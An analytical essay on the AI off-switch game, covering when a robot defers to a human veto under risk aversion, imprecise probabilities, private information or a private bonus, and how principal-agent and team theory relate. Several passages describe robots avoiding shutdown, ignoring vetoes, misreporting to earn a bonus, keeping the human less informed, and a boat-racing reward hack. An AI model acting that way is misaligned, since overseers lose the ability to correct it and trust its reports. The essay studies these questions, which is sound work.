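Campbell-Moore and Salow use a lottery to show that such an agent can refuse free evidence. The same numbers can describe a hotel that is worth −100 to Alice with probability 0.01, 0 with probability 0.89, and 100 with probability 0.10. Hotels worth 0 have plain photographs on their websites, while both wonderful hotels (worth 100) and fraudulent ones (worth −100) have striking photographs. Rob uses r(x) = x² and can look at the photographs for free.

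If he books without looking, the risk-weighted value is

−100 + 0.99² × 100 + 0.10² × 100 = −0.99

so he would rather not book, which is worth 0. If he looks and sees striking photographs, the probability that the hotel is wonderful rises to 10/11. Booking is then worth −100 + (10/11)² × 200, or about 65, and he books. If he sees plain photographs, it makes no difference what he does. Looking therefore has the same results as booking blind, which he values at −0.99, so he prefers not to look. A robot that maximised expected utility would value booking at 9 and have no objection to looking.

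Buchak's explanation is that evidence can mislead. The photographs might lead Rob to book a fraudulent hotel that he would otherwise have avoided. For someone who maximises expected utility, the chance of making a better choice always makes up for this risk, but it may not for someone who gives extra weight to the worst case. Rob could resolve in advance not to book, whatever he sees, but then looking would neither harm nor help him.

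Neth thinks designers might have good reason to build robots with these attitudes to risk, since many people seem to have such attitudes and may want their assistants to share them. A referee suggested that if these robots are less likely to defer, designers could choose not to build them. Neth accepts that this is reasonable but considers having to forgo such robots a significant drawback.

Something similar can happen when a robot has imprecise probabilities, meaning it uses a range of probabilities because its evidence doesn't support a single number. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists imprecise probabilities among the conditions under which Good's theorem fails. Suppose Rob thinks there is exactly a 50 per cent chance that a hotel is good. Booking it is worth 30 if it is good and −20 if it is bad, so the expected value of booking is 5. Alice knows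 whether it is good, but she may be speaking sarcastically, in which case her yes means no. Rob has no idea how likely that is, so his probability for sarcasm ranges from 0 to 1.

Whether Alice says yes or no, Rob's probability that the hotel is good spreads out to cover everything from 0 to 1. If he judges each option by the lowest expected utility in its range, he would refuse to book after either answer and end up with 0. He therefore prefers to book before she can answer.

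The last reason is that Rob may doubt his own reasoning. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent unsure whether it will update by conditionalization can be rationally required to reject free and relevant information. He thinks advanced AI systems should have such doubts, because exact conditionalization is too demanding to compute in many realistic problems and any physical system can malfunction. Even a close approximation doesn't restore Good's guarantee, because any positive probability of failure makes it rational to refuse information in some situation.

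### What a perfect veto changes

These objections affect the off-switch game differently, depending on whether Alice is always right and whether her answer takes effect automatically.

| Possible obstacle | Alice always right, answer takes effect | Alice always right, Rob chooses after hearing her | Alice sometimes wrong, answer takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading answers | Does not arise | Does not arise | Can stop Rob deferring |
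| Extra weight on bad outcomes | No obstacle | No obstacle | Can stop Rob deferring |
| Imprecise probabilities | No obstacle | No obstacle | Can stop Rob deferring |
| Doubt about his own updating | No obstacle | Can stop Rob listening | No obstacle by itself |

With a perfect veto that takes effect automatically, deferring is at least as good as booking or switching off, whatever the hotel is worth. Buchak's rule respects this dominance because r is increasing, so better outcomes never lower an option's value. In the example with the photographs, a perfect Alice would veto the fraudulent hotel. Deferring to her would yield 100 with probability 0.10 and 0 otherwise, so its risk-weighted value would be 0.10² × 100 = 1. The Rob who refused to look at the photographs would therefore ask Alice. If she judged hotels only by their photographs, deferring to her would be worth −0.99, and he would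 switch himself off without asking.

A robot with imprecise probabilities can also accept a perfect veto, because deferring ranks at least as high as the alternatives under every probability in its range. Doubts about updating don't matter here, since Rob has nothing to do after Alice answers.

Those doubts matter if Rob keeps the final choice. If Alice is always right but Rob has a probability δ of responding to her answer backwards, then under Neth's prior listening is worth 40.5 − 41δ. This is the formula for Alice's own errors with δ in place of ε, so if δ is above about 1.2 per cent, Rob should book without listening. But handing her the decision is still worth 40.5. A robot that doesn't trust itself to use an answer correctly therefore has reason both to avoid listening and to defer.

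Neth writes that the off-switch result relies on the robot, Rob, maximising expected utility, being certain to update by conditionalization, and having perfect access to human preferences. This seems too strong, since the first two conditions are unnecessary if the human, Alice, has a perfect veto that takes effect automatically. In a footnote, Neth distinguishes the version of the game in which Alice's answer takes effect automatically from the one in which Rob decides after hearing it. He says the difference has no effect in the original game and matters only if Rob has reasons to avoid information or Alice's answers can mislead.

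Real overseers make mistakes, so the table's column where Alice is sometimes wrong matters most in practice. Even there, giving bad outcomes extra weight can favour deferring. With r(x) = x² and Neth's prior, booking at once is worth about 23.3 and deferring to a perfect Alice is worth 24.3. Rob's incentive to defer is nearly twice that of a Rob who maximises expected utility, and he keeps deferring until Alice's error rate reaches about 2 per cent, rather than 1.2 per cent. A robot that gives bad outcomes extra weight has one more reason to let somebody check its plans. Buchak's theory removes the guarantee that Rob will defer to an imperfect human, but designers shouldn't assume that a more cautious robot will defer less.

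### Should the robot always defer?

One might reply to Neth that Rob is right not to defer. If he has good reason to think a veto is probably a mistake, or that ignoring it would do little harm, Alice is better off on average if he books. Milli and colleagues made a similar case for disobeying people who give irrational orders.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) builds such exceptions into its definition. An earlier definition by Thornley requires an agent to shut down when someone presses the button, and not to try to prevent or cause the press. The revised definition applies only in specified circumstances, because different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different circumstances. It also drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, since it might be better for an agent to encourage one if its actions would lead to catastrophe. Someone then has to specify the circumstances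 in which the definition applies. In the off-switch game, Rob's prior and his model of Alice determine them.

Neth agrees that Rob's reasoning looks acceptable if his prior is reasonable, but it can look very bad if his prior is strange. Suppose Alice gives a misleading answer 5 per cent of the time. A Rob whose prior runs from −40 to 60 defers to her, and one whose prior runs from −10 to 90 does not, although both want what is best for her and have the same model of her mistakes. With a perfect veto, neither would have any reason to avoid asking.

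This matters because the off-switch game was attractive as a way to avoid specifying exactly what people want. If the robot defers only when it has the right prior, designers have to supply that prior, which Neth thinks is probably as hard as writing down the correct reward function. He adapts an example from Russell in which a robot has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the robot is confident that people would accept this and thinks their answer might be misleading, it may go ahead without asking.

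"As hard" may overstate the difficulty. A designer who doesn't know what Alice wants may still be able to make Rob defer by making him unsure that his plan would avoid disaster. Suppose Rob thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the hotel is worth −1,000 and otherwise has Neth's prior. Booking then has an expected value of 29.6, and he defers as long as Alice's error rate is below about 21 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent before. Even a little of this doubt about orange skies would give a robot a strong reason to ask.

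But this works only if Rob thinks Alice would recognise a disaster. If he expected her to approve disastrous hotels as readily as good ones, the extra doubt would add almost nothing to the value of her veto. Adding such doubts to every decision would also make the robot less useful, and the robot might lose them as it learned.

None of this would give Neth the guarantee he wants. In his view, a proof that AI systems will always defer needs strong assumptions that may not hold for real systems, while weaker assumptions cover more systems but prove much less. He grants that a robot might defer in almost all cases, but a single failure could still be irreversible, and he sees no good reason to expect failures to be extremely rare when people so often give misleading signals about what they want.

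## What changes when the robot has private information or goals of its own

In Neth's examples, Rob has no private information to share with Alice and no goals that conflict with hers. The agents that economists study, such as salespeople, usually have both. Adding private information to the off-switch game, and then a conflict of interest, shows how each affects the robot's incentive to defer.

### A robot that knows something the human does not

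AI systems often know more than their supervisors about what a proposed action would do. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives the examples of a robot that has inspected its workspace and a software agent that has read a codebase. Both may know of possible failures that the supervisor can't see. But in the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows.

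In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption. The game starts in a random state of the world, and the human and the robot each observe something about it. The robot then chooses among the same three options. Both players still receive the same payoff, waiting costs nothing, and the human is perfectly rational. The researchers look for the pair of policies with the highest expected payoff, where a policy specifies what a player does after each possible observation.

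In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the robot has a piece of code that is either legacy (compatible only with 1.0) or modern (compatible only with 2.0). The four combinations are equally likely. She knows the version and the robot knows the type of code. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
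|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always waits, the human can't tell which code she is approving, so she goes by the average of her row. She vetoes on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and approves on version 2.0, where it is 2, so the expected payoff is 1. The pair does better if the robot runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. The human still vetoes on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues report that no other pair of policies does as well. So the robot here avoids the off switch half of the time, even though it shares the human's goals and she is perfectly rational.

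This happens because her veto works badly for legacy code. She would stop it on version 1.0, where it is worth 3, and allow it on version 2.0, where it is worth −1. Deferring is therefore worth −0.5 on average and running the code is worth 1, so Δ is −1.5. With modern code, Δ is 2.5. She chooses correctly given what she knows, but the robot knows the code is legacy and can expect her to stop it when it would help and allow it when it would do harm.

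Her answer would still be useful to a robot that could hear it and then choose. A veto reveals that she has version 1.0, so a robot with legacy code should run it after a veto and drop it after an approval. A robot with modern code should do what she says. The code would then run exactly when it is compatible, for an expected payoff of 2. Her answer is valuable in every case, but in the half where the code is legacy, the robot would use it to do the opposite of what she decided.

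### Who should make the decision

The robot could instead tell the human which code it has. She would then approve only compatible code, and the payoff would again be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the robot can report everything it has observed, it always defers in some optimal pair of policies. If the human can report everything she has observed, there is an optimal pair in which the robot never defers. In each case, the player who receives the report has both players' information and can make the decision.

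No report is necessary if one player's observations are redundant, meaning they reveal nothing about the state beyond what the other player's observations reveal. In Blackwell's terms, they are a garbling of the other player's observations. The robot can always defer if its own observations are redundant, and it never needs to defer if the human's are. In the original game, Rob's observations are redundant.

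The off-switch theorem can be extended to cases where Alice doesn't know everything. If she is unsure how much she will enjoy the hotel, Rob can still leave the decision to her if he has only read the same reviews she has. If he has also phoned the hotel and learned about building works next door, he should tell her. If he can't tell her, he may do better for her by deciding alone.

### More information, less deference

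Garber and colleagues show that the robot does not always defer more when the human knows more or when the robot knows less. In a variant of the file example, the human has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 with equal probability, and the code is of type A or type B. The robot again knows only the type of code.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

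If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the robot should always wait. She approves on version 2.0 and vetoes otherwise, for an expected payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, under the best plan she also approves on 1.1, which lets useful type B code run. But she would then also approve type A code on 1.1, where it does harm, and veto it on 1.0, where it helps. The robot therefore runs type A code without asking and waits only with type B. The expected payoff rises to 4/3, and the robot waits half as often.

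Giving the robot less information can also make it defer less. In another of the paper's examples, a robot offers to fix bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. A robot that can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs defers when there are few or some and acts alone when there are many. A robot that can't tell "some" from "many" defers only when there are few. It therefore defers in one-third of cases instead of two-thirds, and the expected payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

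Better information for either player can make the robot defer more or less, but it never lowers the payoff the pair can achieve with its best policies. Garber and colleagues show this by applying a theorem by Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010), and call it the analogue, for their game, of the non-negative value of information. The comparison of "better" and "worse" information must exclude noise that mixes the two players' observations, because such noise could tell one player something about what the other has seen. With that restriction, Good's inequality extends to two players with the same goal.

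The theorem and the examples are consistent because information lets the players distinguish cases that they previously had to treat alike. They can then choose better when to act, which sometimes means having the robot wait more and sometimes less.

### A robot with a limited vocabulary

Communication has a similar effect. If the players can exchange free messages before anyone acts, having more messages to choose from never lowers their best payoff, since they can ignore the extra ones. Garber and colleagues also state that giving the robot more messages can make it defer less. In their appendix example as printed, a robot that always waits can do equally well, but changing the payoffs removes this tie. The version below recasts the example as a hotel booking.

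Rob has found a hotel by the beach, in the mountains or in the city. Alice wants to swim, hike or visit museums, or she just needs a bed. Rob knows only the hotel's location, and Alice knows only what she wants. All twelve combinations are equally likely.

| | Beach | Mountains | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swim | 5 | −10 | −2 |
| Hike | −10 | 5 | −2 |
| Museums | −10 | −10 | 3 |
| Just a bed | 10 | 10 | 10 |

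If Rob can't describe the hotel at all, he should always ask, and Alice should approve only if she just needs a bed. If he can say "beach" or "mountains" but has no word for the city, he should ask about beach and mountain hotels and book city hotels on his own. Once he has a word for all three, he should go back to always asking.

| Words Rob can use | Asking about a city hotel | Booking a city hotel at once | Δ for a city hotel | Average payoff over all hotels |
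|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Beach, mountains | 2 | 2.25 | −0.25 | 3.25 |
| Beach, mountains, city | 3.25 | 2.25 | 1 | 3.58 |

With two words, Rob could ask about a city hotel only by giving it the wrong name. If he called it "mountains", Alice would approve it when she wanted to hike and veto it when she wanted museums. The new words make her answers much more useful for the hotels they describe, but less useful for the remaining hotel. Rob and Alice do better overall, even though Rob consults her less.

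Restricting what the human can say may also reduce deference. In another example from the paper, the robot waits 40 per cent of the time when the human can send one of two messages before it chooses. Without messages, it waits 20 per cent of the time, and the expected payoff falls from 1.3 to 1.

Garber and colleagues argue that a human may have reason to object even to a robot that avoids shutdown only when this raises her average payoff. The payoff function may leave out some of what she cares about, so the policy with the highest payoff need not be the one she would prefer. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice. They also prove that finding the best pair of policies is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large case. An overseer who sees the robot act without asking may therefore be unable to tell whether it is following the best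 joint plan or has made a mistake.

Each of these robots has the same goals as its human. Economists treat problems of this kind as team problems. Private information changes who should decide, and the value of information still explains why.

### A robot with a private bonus

Now suppose that Rob receives a private bonus b whenever the booking goes ahead, whether he makes it alone or Alice approves it. This is a worked illustration, since the game in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has no such bonus. Rob's prior for the hotel's value to Alice again runs from −40 to 60, and she vetoes exactly the hotels that are bad for her. To Rob, booking at once is worth 10 + b. Deferring is worth 18 + 0.6b, because he gets the bonus only if she approves. Compared with booking at once, his incentive to defer is

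Δ = (18 + 0.6b) − (10 + b) = 8 − 0.4b

Rob defers only while the bonus b is below 20. The hotels that Alice vetoes would leave her 20 worse off on average, so a larger bonus makes them worth booking for Rob.

As in Neth's example, Rob's incentive to defer is the value of some information minus what he loses by giving up the final choice. Here the information is the hotel's exact value to Alice. The loss arises because Rob would like to book any hotel worth more than −b to her, whereas she rejects any worth less than 0.

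| Bonus b | Value to Rob of exact information | Loss from Alice's different standard | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 12 |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 4.5 | −4 |

As the bonus grows, Rob becomes keener to book, so less of what he could learn about the hotel would change his mind. His idea of a good booking also moves further from Alice's.

The first row shows a private penalty of 10, such as a dislike of paperwork. The penalty raises the incentive Δ from 8 to 12 because it leaves Rob undecided between booking and not booking, which makes the information more valuable. The conflict of interest itself still subtracts 0.5.

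No bonus or penalty can make Δ positive unless deferring gives Rob information. If Rob already knows U_a, deferring gives him either U_a + b or 0, and he could get either without asking. Waiting for the random breaker can't be worth more than the better of booking and switching off. The conflict weakens an existing incentive to defer, and a large enough bonus removes it, but neither can create one.

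A robot can also have both private information and a goal of its own. In the first file example, a robot that can tell the human which code it has should always defer. If it also earned a bonus for running the code, any bonus above 1 would be enough to make it run legacy code without asking.

### Why shared payoffs make answers credible

Shared payoffs matter in another way if Rob makes the final choice. When Alice's veto takes effect automatically, an honest veto gives her exactly the bookings she wants, so she has no reason to misreport, however large Rob's bonus is. But if she can only advise him, she has to consider how he will use her advice.

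Suppose the bonus is 10 and the hotel is worth −5 to her. If she tells Rob so, he books it, because the bonus makes it worth 5 to him. She does better to say only "no". Rob can't then distinguish this hotel from much worse ones, so he estimates its value to her at −20 and doesn't book it. With a bonus of 30, even a plain "no" leaves him expecting to gain 10 from booking, so he books the hotel whatever she says and her answer is useless to both of them.

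*Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) analyses this problem in general. A better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, whose choice then affects both of them. In an equilibrium, neither party could gain by changing strategy alone. In every equilibrium of the model, the sender in effect divides the range of possible values into intervals and reports only which interval contains the true one. Under some further assumptions, and if the two parties coordinate on the equilibrium with the most intervals, the receiver does better as their preferences become more similar.

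To see why the sender stays vague, suppose that Alice's ideal hotel budget could be anything from 0 to 100 and that Rob wants to spend 10 more than her ideal. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between what Rob spends and what that person wants him to spend. If Rob believed any exact figure Alice gave, she would name one 10 too low. He would expect this and add more, so exact figures would not be credible. She can credibly tell him only whether her ideal is below or above 70. He then spends 45 or 95, and she is indifferent between the two if her ideal is exactly 70. She could credibly distinguish seven intervals if he wanted to overspend by only 1, but could tell him nothing useful if he wanted to overspend by 25 or more.

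According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), when sender and receiver have the same interests, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. When their interests are directly opposed, every equilibrium has the same payoffs as one in which the messages carry no information. The signalling game of Benavoli and colleagues is an example of the first case, because its robot maximises the human's payoff. Even in that case, honest communication isn't guaranteed, because the sender and receiver still need to agree on what the messages mean.

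The same difficulty arises when Rob reports private information to Alice. Suppose he knows that noise from building works makes the hotel worth −20 to her, but he would earn a bonus of 30 from the booking. If she would approve a quiet hotel, he gains by telling her that it is quiet. A sensible Alice who knows about the bonus would therefore ignore his report, even when it is true. In the examples of Garber and colleagues, the robot's reports solve the problem of private information only because the human has no such reason to doubt them.

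### When more information does harm

Good's theorem is about someone whose surroundings don't react to what she learns, but other people do react. In *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*, Hirshleifer (1971) concluded that a community of identical people should pay an outsider nothing to tell all of them which future state would occur. London and Mohseni cite the article for the wider point that other people's responses to information can make things worse.

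Insurance shows how free information can leave everyone worse off in expectation. Two farmers know that one of them will harvest 100 and the other nothing, with equal chances for each. If each values a harvest at its square root, agreeing to split the harvest equally is worth about 7.1 to each, and having no agreement is worth 5 on average. If somebody publishes a free and perfect forecast before they sign, the farmer due to harvest 100 will refuse to share, so both would have preferred, beforehand, that nobody publish it.

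More information can also leave Rob worse off. Suppose his bonus is 10 and Alice, who knows this, could make the booking herself for an expected gain of 17.8, net of the trouble. If Rob hears only her yes or no, using him is worth 18 to her and 24 to him. If he could also read the hotel's exact value in her diary before making the final choice, he would book every hotel worth more than −10 to her. Her expected gain from using him would then fall to 17.5, less than she gets by booking herself, so she would stop using him and he would get nothing. Rob should therefore refuse even a free look at the diary if she would find out about it. With no bonus, he would book the same hotels with or without the diary, and she would have no reason to dismiss him.

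When the players share a payoff and use their best joint policies, the theorem on better information rules out harm of this kind. Shared payoffs alone are not enough. Garber and colleagues also study a human who ignores what she could infer from the robot's decision to wait, partly because experiments suggest that people reason only a step or two ahead about others when they can't coordinate beforehand. In the paper's example, she is in one of three situations, the robot observes either A or B, and all six combinations are equally likely.

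| | Robot observes A | Robot observes B |
|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Situation 2 | 2 | −3 |
| Situation 3 | −4 | −4 |

If she can tell only whether she is in situation 3, she approves in the other two, where the average is 0.25. The robot waits after A and switches itself off after B, for an expected payoff of 1/2. If she can tell all three apart, she also vetoes in situation 2, where the average is −0.5, and the expected payoff drops to 1/3. She vetoes because she doesn't realise that the robot could screen out the bad case for her. A human who understood this would approve in situation 2, and the extra information would do no harm. Because she doesn't, the robot has a reason to keep her less informed. Garber and colleagues compare this result to work on AI systems that tamper with human observations.

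Agency structure thus helps determine when one party can trust and use what the other knows. A veto can be perfectly accurate about U_a and still fail to influence a robot whose bonus exceeds 20. Someone deciding how far to rely on an off switch therefore needs to know both the overseer's error rate and how much the robot stands to gain from the actions the overseer would veto.

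## What principal-agent economics contributed

A private bonus gives Rob the sort of interests that economists expect an agent to have, but the off-switch theorem is about a robot without them. How much principal-agent economics contributed depends on whether one means posing the problem, supplying the reasoning in the proof, or guiding later research.

### What the authors acknowledge

In a short passage on related work, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the human in the off-switch game to a company and the robot to its employee. The company has to choose wages that lead the employee to act in the company's interest. They add that there is "no inherent misalignment" between the human and an artificial agent, and that misalignment arises because designers can't write a reward function that encourages the right behaviour in every situation. They call this directly analogous to the incompleteness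 economists study in contracts, and cite a 2009 article by Jean Tirole.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced CIRL, the same four researchers (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had already compared human and artificial agents. They call the human the principal and the robot the agent, and cite the management scholar Steven Kerr, who in 1975 described many cases of "rewarding A, while hoping for B", such as universities that reward good grades in the hope that students will learn something. They write that people are misaligned because they have desires of their own, whereas misalignment in AI comes entirely from the difference in information, since anyone who could characterise the correct reward function could program it into the machine. This is close to the informational explanation, although it appears in a paragraph about principal-agent models.

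In his dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell says he thinks economists' strategic explanations for incomplete contracts apply less readily to AI, because an artificial agent's preferences are much more of a blank slate than a person's.

Economists deserve part of the credit for posing the off-switch problem. They had studied how to get someone to act for you when you can't spell out everything you want, but they had not asked why a machine would leave its switch alone. That question came from computer science. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their model as similar in spirit to the shutdown problem of Soares and colleagues, which Neth says they cite as inspiration. They also compare their random switch, which never gives the robot a positive reason to wait, to the indifference that Soares's group found. The broader worry about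 giving a machine the wrong purpose predates most of economists' formal work on agency, which they did from the 1970s onwards. The CIRL paper opens with a 1960 warning about it from the mathematician Norbert Wiener.

### Auditing the proof

*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) lists the main contributions of contract theory as incentive constraints, participation constraints, and the design of contracts when one party can't observe the other's type, costs or actions. The table adds diverging interests, which make these tools necessary, and compares each item with the proof of the off-switch theorem.

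| Feature | Company and salesperson | Off-switch game | Does the proof use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverging interests | She would prefer to work less hard for the same pay | Both players receive the same payoff | No |
| Hidden action | The company can't see how hard she works | Rob announces his plan and keeps to it | No |
| Private information | She knows things about her work that the company doesn't | Alice knows U_a and Rob doesn't | Yes, but the principal has it |
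| Participation constraint | The job must be at least as good for her as her next-best option | Nobody has to persuade Rob to take part | No |
| Incentive constraint | Working hard must pay her at least as well as taking it easy | Deferring must be at least as good for Rob as his other options | It is the conclusion, not a premise |
| Contract | The company chooses her salary and commission | The model fixes the payoffs in advance | No |

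Private information is the only item the proof assumes, and it isn't unique to agency problems. A driller also lacks information about the rock beneath her, and as the sensor example showed, the proof works just as well if Alice's knowledge is stored in a device.

The condition Δ ≥ 0 has the same form as an incentive constraint in contract theory, but nobody has to design a contract to satisfy it. Suppose that extra effort costs the salesperson 5 and raises the company's expected profit by 20. She will make the effort only if her commission is at least 25 per cent, so the company has to design her pay accordingly. Rob's payoff, by contrast, already includes everything that Alice gains, and he loses nothing by asking her, so he meets the constraint whenever deferring makes her better off on average.

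Economists know of a contract that puts an agent in nearly the same position, in which the company sells the business to the salesperson for a fixed sum and lets her keep whatever it earns. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains that this gives the agent an incentive to choose the most productive action, if she is risk-neutral and can afford the price. The paper compares selling the firm to the agent with giving a robot the true human utility function. The off-switch game starts after the equivalent of this sale, with a robot that has the owner's payoff but doesn't know how large it will be. A designer who can't build such a robot still faces the whole agency problem, which the theorem doesn't address.

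### The history of the value-of-information theorem

The reasoning in the proof is older than agency theory. Neth credits Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson, David Blackwell, Leonard Savage and Ronald Howard with results similar to Good's. Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who died in 1930, left a proof in a note unpublished until 1990. In 1931 Hosiasson, a Polish logician, asked why people prefer probabilities based on more evidence. She answered that someone who will act on a probability can expect to do better if it is based on more evidence. Good's 1967 note took up a similar puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, about why you should look for more evidence if a probability correctly reflects the evidence you already have.

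Blackwell and Savage asked what an experiment is worth to a decision-maker. In 1966, Howard put a price on information using the example of a company bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs or its competitors' bids. He calculated how much the company should pay a clairvoyant to reveal either.

None of these proofs depends on one person acting for another, although economists were involved in this work from early on. Paxton names both Savage and the economist Kenneth Arrow among Blackwell's collaborators. Contract theorists later developed their own results about the value of a signal. In 1979 Bengt Holmström showed that a company can generally improve an employee's contract by using any extra signal that is informative about her effort.

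But the company gains from such a signal because the salesperson knows in advance that her pay will depend on it. By the time the company sees the month's sales figures, she has already worked hard or taken things easy, and the figures can't change that. Alice's answer, by contrast, is worth 8 because it determines whether the booking goes ahead. In the off-switch theorem, information serves only to improve a decision, never to reward or punish anyone for what they have already done.

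The off-switch paper uses the value-of-information theorem to explain why its result holds, but its bibliography could make economics seem more important. It cites Kerr, Tirole and a survey of incentives by the economist Robert Gibbons, but not Good, Blackwell or Howard. The closest it comes to a source for the theorem is Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, which it cites for another purpose.

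### Team theory

In the 1950s the economist Jacob Marschak began to study teams, which he defined as groups whose members have the same interests but different information. He and Roy Radner presented the theory in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). The solution to a team problem is the set of rules, one for each member, that gives the team the highest expected payoff. Each rule specifies what a member should do after each thing that member might observe.

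In the original hotel example, Alice and Rob form a team in which Alice observes U_a and Rob observes nothing. Their best rules are for Rob to wait and for Alice to approve the booking if it is worth 0 or more to her. These rules give a payoff of 18, compared with 10 without her information, so the information is worth 8 to the team, which equals Δ.

Team theory also explains why the human follows a rational policy, which Good's theorem takes as given and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume. In the team problem, that policy is part of the solution because no other rule for the human would do better once the robot waits.

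The off-switch theorem assumes that Alice would choose sensibly if Rob asked her. Without that assumption, the team can get stuck at 10. Suppose Alice's rule is to veto everything and Rob's is to book without asking. Neither can improve the result alone, because Rob would get 0 if he asked, and Alice's rule makes no difference while he doesn't. Radner called such rules person-by-person optimal, meaning that no single member can improve on them, although the members might do better by changing their rules together.

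The problem in the CIRL paper has the same structure over many steps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe finding the best joint policy as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which is in effect a team problem that unfolds over time. Such problems are extremely hard to solve in general, but in CIRL the only private information is what the human wants, so the paper can reduce the problem to one with a single decision maker. This decision maker is an imagined coordinator who sees everything that both players can see and gives each player a rule for responding to private information. At least one optimal joint policy then depends only on the current state and the robot's beliefs about what the human wants.

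Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a human who wants paperclips and staples. Her value for each paperclip is θ, between 0 and 1, and her value for each staple is 1 − θ. She first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. If she considers only the value of her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes she is choosing this way infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth only 1, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that the shared reward alone gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

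Team theory is probably the closest precedent in economics for the off-switch game. Its members share a payoff but have different information, and what Alice wants is one more fact that some members know and others don't. The precedent is logical rather than acknowledged, since the off-switch paper doesn't cite Marschak or Radner. Team theorists look for good rules and assume that members will follow them, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask what the robot has reason to do if it can disable the switch. With a shared payoff, the two questions have nearly the same answer. The answers diverge once a member has other goals, because the group is then no longer a team.

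### Incomplete contracts and the robot's uncertainty

Principal-agent economics deserves more credit for the theorem's assumptions. If Alice could tell Rob exactly what she wanted, he would have nothing to ask her. Economists have spent decades studying why people can't write down exactly what they want.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the ideal as a complete contingent contract, which specifies the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts fall far short of this. Someone who agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 presumably doesn't mean to promise delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, and the buyer doesn't mean to pay for rotten peas, but the agreement includes neither condition.

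Most of the reasons economists give for incomplete contracts have a counterpart in reward design. Alice may fail to think of nightclubs when she tells Rob what she likes in a hotel. She may think of them but decide that listing every kind of noise isn't worth an evening. She may care about a hotel's atmosphere but be unable to describe it in terms Rob could apply. Or she may prefer to leave some points open until she knows more about her trip. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, and that AI researchers should design for them, as economists do when they look for the best incomplete contract.

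These reasons make a good case for assuming that Alice can't specify her utility function, but none of them requires a conflict of interest. Someone planning her own holiday can't foresee everything either, and may also put off decisions until she knows more. The reasons most characteristic of agency are strategic. For example, a seller might not mention a gap in a contract because raising it would reveal something that lowers the price. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that the strategic reasons apply less obviously to AI, since people don't bargain with machines over their rewards, although they suggest that a powerful future system might withhold information to stop people from rewriting its reward function.

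An incomplete reward function also doesn't by itself make a robot uncertain about what its designer wants. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle around the targets without finishing the race. The reward was incomplete, but nothing in the system represented any doubt about it. Incomplete contracts explain why a designer should build a robot that represents its doubt, as Rob does, but not how to build one. One method in Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, inverse reward design, has the robot treat the reward function it receives as evidence about what its designer intended.

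Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that an AI agent and its designer share a goal in principle, which they call a "seemingly critical difference" between the two fields. They reply that a conflict arises once the AI pursues a stated reward that differs from what people want, because each side then tries to do well by its own standard. This is true of the boat-racing system and of a robot that counts only delivered coffee, but not of Rob, whose standard is whatever Alice's turns out to be.

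An example from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield shows how differently the two approaches deal with gaps. A worker agrees to carry boxes across a room for a fixed sum per box. One day a vase is in the way, and she walks around it even though the contract doesn't mention vases. Otherwise, they explain, she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job, or feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. They conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need to draw on norms and institutions outside the robot's reward function, much as the worker does. The off-switch game has no courts, reputations or guilt, but a robot like Rob would stop and ask about the vase because the vase might matter to Alice.

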